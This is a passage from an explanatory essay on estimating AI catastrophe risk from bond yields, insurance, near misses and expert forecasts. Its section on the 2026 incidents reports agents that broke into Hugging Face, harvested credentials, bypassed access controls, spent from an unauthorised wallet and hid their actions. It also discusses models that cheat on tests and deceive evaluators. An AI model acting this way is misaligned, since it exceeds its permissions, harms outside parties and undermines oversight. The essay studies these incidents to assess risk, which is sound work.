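The pattern was clearer when Andrews and Farboodi grouped the releases by how forecasts of general AI moved around them. The website Metaculus has long collected forecasts from the public of when the first general AI system will arrive. The typical forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17, with a p-value of 0.007 for the shorter window. The direction of the result stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, which matters because GPT-4 was released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

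To interpret such a fall, they used a model close to the formula above, with γ set to 2. In this model, the average release was equivalent to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance). The second number is twice the first because γ multiplies growth but not the chance of extinction.

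Taken literally, the second number means that each new model made investors less worried about extinction or less hopeful of abundance. It is hard to believe that this explains the whole effect. The falls add up to 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors in November 2022 must already have put the yearly chance of extinction or abundance at 2.9% or more, unless other news kept pushing it back up. Few people on Wall Street were talking about a chance that high before ChatGPT.

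Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence against it. As with the bond and the put, a change in the chance of extinction shouldn't affect the relative price of two bonds that mature on the same day. But long-term ordinary Treasury bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones around the releases. So something else must also have changed, perhaps expected inflation, though the test can't rule out that fear of extinction played a part.

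### Other reasons for yields to fall

The simplest alternative is that investors expected AI to slow consumption growth. On 15 October 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the fall to fears about AI and growth. This is consistent with the alternative, but a single day's change is weak evidence.

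Growth could also speed up without helping the people who set bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University that models an economy where AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets. People who rely on wages and hold safe bonds expect to be worse off, so they save more. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates, which shows that the result depends heavily on who is assumed to benefit.

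Ricardo Caballero, whose work Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, offers a more optimistic explanation for falling yields. AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and because they save a larger share of what they have, demand for safe assets rises. This pushes yields down even if everyone expects to consume more.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer an explanation based on the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), they calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, because a larger economy pays more tax. If investors fully believed in that growth, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of improved government finances in the price of insurance against an American default. They found no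 consistent movement around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) raises a different kind of doubt by adding open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, yields fell by about ten basis points around the closed models but rose by about ten around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use much the same technology, which weakens the possible explanation that open models frighten investors because users can strip out their safeguards. Björkegren also warns that the release dates may coincide with other things that move markets. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the difference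 Andrews and Farboodi rely on most.

Another possible explanation is that investors became *more* afraid of a catastrophe they would survive. With γ at 2 and a 40% fall in consumption, a rise of only 0.055 percentage points in its yearly probability would lower yields as much as the average release did. We therefore can't tell from bond yields even whether fear of catastrophe went up or down. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't determine from their data which explanation is right. They do have reasonable evidence that investors take AI seriously enough to change the prices of assets unrelated to it.

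### AI shares as protection against AI

Fear of AI can raise AI companies' share prices, even though an AI catastrophe would presumably hurt those companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, considers investors who buy AI shares as a hedge against losing their jobs to AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and his preface lists several mistakes, but the basic mechanism is easy to follow.

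In the model, each year carries a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. If one occurs, the economy grows by half, but most households' share of it halves, so their consumption falls by a quarter. With relative risk aversion (γ) of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. Because AI stocks pay most when households need money most, investors will pay extra for them, as they do for a put option.

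Some singularities kill everyone instead, and then no share pays anything. Chen reports how many times its yearly dividend each kind of share would sell for:

| Yearly chance of a survivable singularity | Yearly chance of extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | none | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8% | none | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |

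If a fifth of singularities are fatal, AI shares lose 23% of their value and other shares lose 10%. Chen concludes that extinction risk narrows the gap between the two, but nearly all of that change happens because there are fewer singularities in which AI shares pay off. The last two rows have the same chance of a survivable singularity, and adding a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction lowers the value of AI shares by only about 3% and barely changes the ratio between the two valuations. An investor who saw AI shares at 1.7 times the valuation of other shares could not tell whether the prices reflected any risk of extinction.

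Spending by AI companies is another possible source of evidence. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) notes that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and would risk bankruptcy if their profits didn't grow to match. Such spending is evidence that the companies expect AI to be enormously profitable, but it provides little evidence about danger, because a company that expected enormous profits would build the same data centres whether or not it also thought AI might cause extinction.

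### What an insurance exclusion means

Some insurers have been seeking to limit their coverage of AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

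Insurers cover frequent losses, such as crashes by teenage drivers, by charging higher premiums, so an AI exclusion doesn't by itself show that they think AI is dangerous. Losses that happen together are harder to insure. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from an AI system, its expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, actual claims will nearly always be below $130 million, so the insurer can charge a little over $100 million in total and keep a modest reserve.

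Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance of a single flaw that hits all of them at once. Each customer faces the same danger as before, and the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs access to $10 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that much money at risk, the insurer has to charge about $600 million, six times the expected loss. Many customers would refuse to pay that, so the insurer might as well exclude the risk.

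Uncertainty about the probability has a similar effect. An insurer who can't tell whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 3% will want to charge enough to cover 3%, and customers who believe the lower figure will think that price is far too high. An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that a risk is high and better evidence that it is correlated or hard to estimate. AI risk is correlated because thousands of businesses rely on a few companies' models, and it is hard to estimate because those models keep changing.

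Most exclusions are also aimed at much smaller harms than a catastrophe, such as libel by a chatbot. Liability policies have limits, so an insurer with $1 billion at stake loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $5 trillion one. The premium can't reflect how much worse the second would be.

The *absence* of an exclusion is even weaker evidence. Before September 2001, most American commercial policies covered terrorism without a separate charge. After the attacks, insurers began to exclude it, and in 2002 Congress committed the government to sharing the largest losses. Like option traders in early 1987, the insurers had priced a disaster as if it were very unlikely.

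### Underwriting a disaster on paper

Insurers' skills might be useful even where they won't sell a policy. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse risks from the most advanced AI, proposes that one group of people write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the estimates into a range of possible losses and repeat the exercise as they learned more. The paper also recommends that the writers and underwriters be independent of each other, and that each scenario spell out the chain of causes and what might interrupt it.

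Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the underwriters give an attack on power grids a 0.5% yearly chance and a cost of $200 billion, a banking failure 1% and $100 billion, and an engineered pandemic 0.1% and $5 trillion. The expected losses are $1 billion, $1 billion and $5 billion a year. If the underwriters had put the pandemic at 0.02% instead, the total would fall from $7 billion to $3 billion. So the total depends mostly on the pandemic's probability, which is the hardest of these estimates to check. The total also covers only the scenarios someone has thought of, so it grows with each one added.

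The method still improves on a single unexplained number, because a critic can see which scenario matters most and argue about that one. But an underwriter who is only filling in a form loses nothing by being wrong.

A *catastrophe bond* for AI would produce an estimate of the risk backed by investors' money. Investors in such a bond deposit, say, $100 million for three years and earn a few percentage points a year more than on a safe bond. If a specified disaster happens, they lose the deposit, which goes to whoever bought the protection. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI bond would need a precise trigger, such as an AI-run cyberattack that causes $50 billion of damage, and a trusted party to decide whether AI was responsible. Its price would imply only a risk-neutral probability, and only for a disaster that the financial system survived. But researchers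 would have a public estimate for a defined event over a fixed period, which neither interest rates nor insurance exclusions provide.

### Can prices judge past research?

Bond yields fluctuate too much to reveal the effect of even extremely valuable safety research. Suppose a safety technique cut the yearly chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. In a population of eight billion, that would save 800,000 lives a year on average. It would lower long-term yields by one basis point, if investors understood it at once and nothing else changed. If yields typically move by about six basis points a day, an economist who looked at the 30 trading days after each such breakthrough would need nearly 4,500 breakthroughs to detect the effect.

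Like a disaster-free record, calm markets can't show whether AI was safe anyway or was made safe. Prices are more useful for comparing a funder's stated beliefs with those of investors. Real yields of about 3% are hard to reconcile with investors expecting a 10% yearly chance of extinction, so a funder who gave that figure disagreed with the market and should be able to explain why. A funder who feared a 1% yearly chance, or a catastrophe with survivors, did not clearly disagree with the market, because ordinary changes in borrowing and inflation would hide the effect of either belief on yields. A funder who did disagree may still have been right, because someone who correctly foresees extinction has no good way to profit from it and so has little power to move prices.

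## Can near misses and test results stand in for the missing catastrophe?

Market prices can show only what investors believe about a disaster. Nuclear regulators have more direct evidence, because minor reactor failures are far more common than core meltdowns. A *precursor* is a lesser event, such as a near miss, in which some of the steps leading to a catastrophe occur. Precursor analysis uses these events to estimate how often all the steps would occur together.

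### Counting the steps of a meltdown

Suppose a reactor core melts only if the plant loses outside power, the backup generators then fail, and the crew can't restore power in time. Over ten years, to use invented numbers, an industry loses outside power 20 times. The generators fail on one of those occasions, and the crew restores power. In simulator drills, crews fail one time in ten. The expected number of meltdowns over the ten years is then

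20 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.1,

or 1% a year. The rule of three gives only an upper bound of 30% a year from ten years without a meltdown.

Each fraction has to be the chance that a step happens given that the earlier ones have. A storm that cuts the power may also flood the generators, so their record in routine tests could be misleading.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a precursor programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. They generally count an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. The worst event on the NRC's list happened in 1975 at Browns Ferry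 in Alabama, where an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire. One reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%.

The number of precursors is a poor measure of the danger. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American reactors had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

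The NRC's list also allows a rough check on the method. The probabilities of the significant precursors from 1973 to January 1979 add up to 0.91, so we would expect about one case of core damage. In March 1979, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. The probabilities of the significant precursors from then until mid-2024 add up to only 0.11, and no other American commercial reactor had core damage in that time.

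This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NRC scored the early events with hindsight and one accident is also compatible with an expected number of 0.3 or 3. The sums are probably somewhat too high as well, because the NRC scores a power cut for the chance that the generators might have failed, even if they worked, and also scores the cases where they did fail. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of a more than fiftyfold fall in the yearly risk. Regulators who counted only meltdowns would have needed about 19 years without one to rule out the 1970s rate.

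### Two ways to misread a near miss

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

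The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* did little to settle the dispute between engineers and managers over the shuttle's risk. That run of successes had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and almost a 100% chance if the managers were, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The seals were much better evidence. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a new bridge's expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

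Officials also changed what counted as a failure. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition none of the shuttle's engines had failed.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found the same complacency in experiments. Students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

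The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost occurred. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses and points out that the same event can be seen either way.

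A near miss does not necessarily mean serious danger. American reactors had ten precursors in 2024, but the NRC estimated that nearly all of them raised the chance of core damage by less than 1 in 100,000.

A near miss is evidence about how often the defences are challenged and, if they stopped the challenge, about how well they work. Suppose an operator expects one challenge every ten years and thinks its last barrier is equally likely to be a strong one that fails 1% of the time or a weak one that fails 50% of the time. The operator would estimate the yearly chance of disaster at about 2.6%. Then ten challenges come in one year, and the barrier stops them all. A weak barrier would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, so the operator can be almost certain that the barrier is strong. But if ten challenges a year are now normal, the yearly chance of disaster has risen to about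 10%. Estimating the risk therefore requires both the number of challenges and how reliably the barrier stops them.

### The AI incidents of 2026

One route to an AI catastrophe would begin with an agent doing something nobody authorised. The agent would then break into outside systems, go unnoticed for long enough to matter, acquire the means to do harm on the scale of a war or pandemic, and use them before anyone could stop it. In several incidents in 2026, agents completed the early steps.

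OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most elaborate near miss, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". In July, agents taking an internal test of hacking skills reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents were looking for answers to test problems that no OpenAI model had solved. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and some left their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on the board in late May, but the staff who handled a security problem in early July did not know about the board and accidentally erased it when they rebuilt a server. The agents soon set up another.

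*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

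Forlini reports that OpenAI marked as critical both the hospital-bed case and one in which an agent looking up public data accessed and changed internal systems. The four cases OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began a hacking test on 25 July in which some agents went beyond the test's limits. The test ran on controlled networks built to resemble real ones, and the agents had instructions to act as cybersecurity experts. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events the institute identified involved an OpenAI model and that the rest involved another company's models.

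None of these agents is known to have had the means to cause a catastrophe or to have tried to cause one. The earlier steps were present to different degrees:

| Incident | Unauthorised action | Outside systems | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Broke into many servers | About nine days before OpenAI detected it |
| Hospital-bed data, June | Yes | Got around access controls | About four months before disclosure |
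| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | Yes | Spent money from a wallet it found online | More than two months before discovery |
| UK test, July | Yes | Went beyond the scope of the test | At most nine days before the institute told OpenAI |

Agents have also tried to hide what they were doing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents from before July. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. But METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

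These lists depend heavily on what companies notice and choose to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious ones within 15 days. An earlier article by Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), says September's cases were the first under a new disclosure framework. A rising count could therefore mean more misbehaviour, better detection or more openness.

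A short public summary is also rarely enough to establish the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Nuclear analysts have had reports with this kind of detail for decades.

A precursor calculation multiplies the number of incidents by the chance that the remaining steps to catastrophe would follow. If there are five serious break-ins a year and each has a 1 in 100 chance of growing into a catastrophe, the hazard is about 5% a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the hazard is 0.005%. The NRC can estimate this chance from plant models and the failure records of pumps and valves. Nobody has similar models or records for AI, so the result depends almost entirely on a probability that we can't get from the incidents themselves.

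The calculation also covers only catastrophes that begin with an agent acting on its own, so it gives almost no information about the chance that a person will use AI to make a pathogen.

### From small failures to large ones

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare disaster is to look at how quickly incidents become less frequent as they get larger. The sizes of earthquakes and wars roughly follow a *power law*, in which the share of events larger than x is proportional to x^−α. Barro and Liao used the same kind of curve for economic disasters.

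Suppose 100 AI incidents a year cost more than $1 million each. If the power-law exponent α is 1, incidents a million times as large are a million times as rare, so one costing more than $1 trillion happens about once in 10,000 years. But 100 incidents are only enough to estimate α to within about 0.2. If α is 0.8, an incident that large happens about once in 630 years, and if α is 1.2, about once in 160,000. The exponent may also change somewhere beyond the largest incident on record.

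A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts before users send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic extrapolated from a small number of requests to a large one, instead of from small harms to large ones. They estimated the chance that each test prompt would produce a particular harmful response, looked at how the highest of these chances grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend.

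Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a particular dangerous response, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with the next tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. They are useful to a company about to release a model, but each covers only one known kind of response, and a dangerous response is only one step towards a catastrophe.

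A catastrophic action might be so rare that it would not appear even in billions of tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such an action from the model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is active 1% of the time. The chance that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if they are always active together. The estimate therefore depends on understanding how the features are related.

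One proposed method approximates the range of values in the network's first layer, uses that to approximate the range in the next layer, and continues to the output. In the Alignment Research Center's experiments up to then, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling, which tests suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for the extra testing. The center's methods also need a program that can recognise a catastrophic action, which the researchers did not know how to build.

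### Do large failures have the same causes as small ones?

Most of this extrapolation assumes that large failures come from the same causes as small ones. Some disasters fit that assumption. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, an event the NRC scores at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. *Challenger* was destroyed by a more severe form of the seal damage engineers had already seen.

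The Hugging Face break-in also grew out of a smaller problem. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during an earlier training run, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, similarly says that if the program that scores an agent's work doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. Someone who had tracked the minor cheating could reasonably have expected a more serious case.

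The assumption is weaker for causes that the smaller events didn't involve. The worst precursor on the NRC's list was a fire, yet most of the NRC's plant models leave out internal fires, internal floods or both. Analysts have to assess those dangers separately. The programme also excludes security-related reports. A saboteur can choose to disable the generators because the power is out, so the usual frequency of each failure is weak evidence of how often they will coincide.

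The same problem arises when people try to misuse AI. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one random question in a billion may give it much more often to someone who is searching for wording that gets it.

A model that deliberately hides its behaviour would be even harder to assess. MIRI's reliability essay warns that training a model to pass safety tests may also teach it to recognise and cheat on them. The training would then hide failures that developers could previously see. A model that behaved well until it had a real chance to take control might produce no small failures from which to extrapolate.

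The Alignment Research Center argues that even a deceptive model would probably mistake a test for a real opportunity now and then, so its chance of catastrophic behaviour in testing should be higher than an honest model's, though perhaps still tiny. This difference would help only if researchers could measure such small probabilities. If a new model misbehaves less often than the old one in ordinary tests, it may be safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

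### How far should the incidents change anyone's mind?

The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that AI agents only do what people tell them to do, but weaker evidence about the yearly chance of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, after four years without a catastrophe, the sceptic should have put the chance that a 10% annual hazard was real at 7%, and the worried researcher should have put it at 86%.

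Suppose that incidents like those of 2026 had an 80% chance of happening by now if the hazard is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't, because careless testing can lead to break-ins even if nothing worse would follow. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7, which should raise the sceptic's probability that the hazard is real to 17% and the researcher's to 94%. The incidents therefore more than cancel the effect of the disaster-free years. But if the incidents were 70% likely even without the hazard, the ratio is only 1.1, and the sceptic's probability should be about 8%. Both sides would be more credible if they had written down such figures before 2026.

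The sceptic can defend a fairly high figure partly because several of the most serious incidents happened during tests. The Hugging Face and UK incidents both began with hacking tests, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for its test. Developers can also fix some of the conditions that led to the incidents, as OpenAI has since done by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation.

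Published test results are also a selective sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations, but its catalogue includes only the 18 incidents from those evaluations that it considered most interesting. Most of the 24 cases it took from company documents probably happened in real use, which makes them better evidence of how agents behave with ordinary instructions.

An agent might also attack in a test because it treats the target as imaginary. Written reasoning published by OpenAI counts against this explanation for at least some of the Hugging Face agents. In it, one agent recognised that it was attacking an unrelated company, arguably without permission, and put its goal first.

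If agents with normal safeguards had carried out similar break-ins during everyday work, it would be much harder to argue that the incidents were 30% likely in a world without the hazard. If they were only 10% likely in that world, the ratio would be 8, and the sceptic should move from 7% to 37%.

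## How far can expert forecasts of catastrophe be trusted?

Nobody has the failure records needed to estimate how often an AI break-in would grow into a catastrophe, and markets put no separate price on extinction, so any probability has to come from somebody's judgement. The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

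### The tournament

Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The other 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants wrote forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and could earn money by persuading others. Because no one could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction, the institute rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting each other's forecasts.

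The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. A later paper by the organisers, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that participants may have looked for support for what they already believed, especially about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts should have moved closer together over the four months. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about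 AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The two medians also reflect each group's views only roughly. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. How the question was asked probably affected the tournament less, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate tenfold.

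### The forecasts that came due

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

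Each of the four results favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone, because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. If they were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

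The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to believe. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, so a funder couldn't use these results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. This isn't very surprising, since someone can be good at predicting test scores and the price of hydrogen without knowing what a very capable AI system would do.

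### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change was due to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public.

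The worried group and the sceptics could each summarise the other side's arguments well, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

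The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct. The worried participants also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. To show how an informative question can leave a large disagreement in place, it gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's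 estimate to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%. Both are still far from an estimate of 20%.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and the superforecasters have become less sceptical about how capable AI will be. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median date for general AI was 2047, three years before the experts'. Both groups may still be too cautious. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, they predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

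The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the probability of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. For the period up to 2030, the estimates are 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

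Another large study's forecasts seem far more alarming, but its definition of "catastrophic" is broad. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or severe damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is far below the scale of a depression.

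Even allowing for that, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. The institute's panel also considered an AI event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. That implies a chance of about 16% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from just one category, dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap a great deal, and only one of the studies counts damage to democracy, but people who rate 24 risks one at a time may also not notice the overall probability their answers imply. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

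Agreement among forecasters is also weak evidence that they are right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine-tenths of the answers from 1,321 human AI researchers fell between 0% and 70%, with a median of 5%. The models had probably absorbed published polls from their training data, so their consensus adds almost nothing to those polls. Human forecasters also read the polls, which may make their agreement less informative too.

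### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a personal record of accuracy, but none of these is available for extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast forecasts of AI catastrophe with forecasts of asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the comparisons people have proposed for AI, with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. A forecaster's good record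 in other subjects doesn't help much, because we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

Expert estimates of the risk of catastrophe may be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. A bias like that in election forecasts would become obvious after a few elections, but forecasts of extinction have no comparable check.

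Before the tournament began, some of its organisers had made a similar admission in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). They wrote that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

### Scoring a forecast of something that doesn't happen

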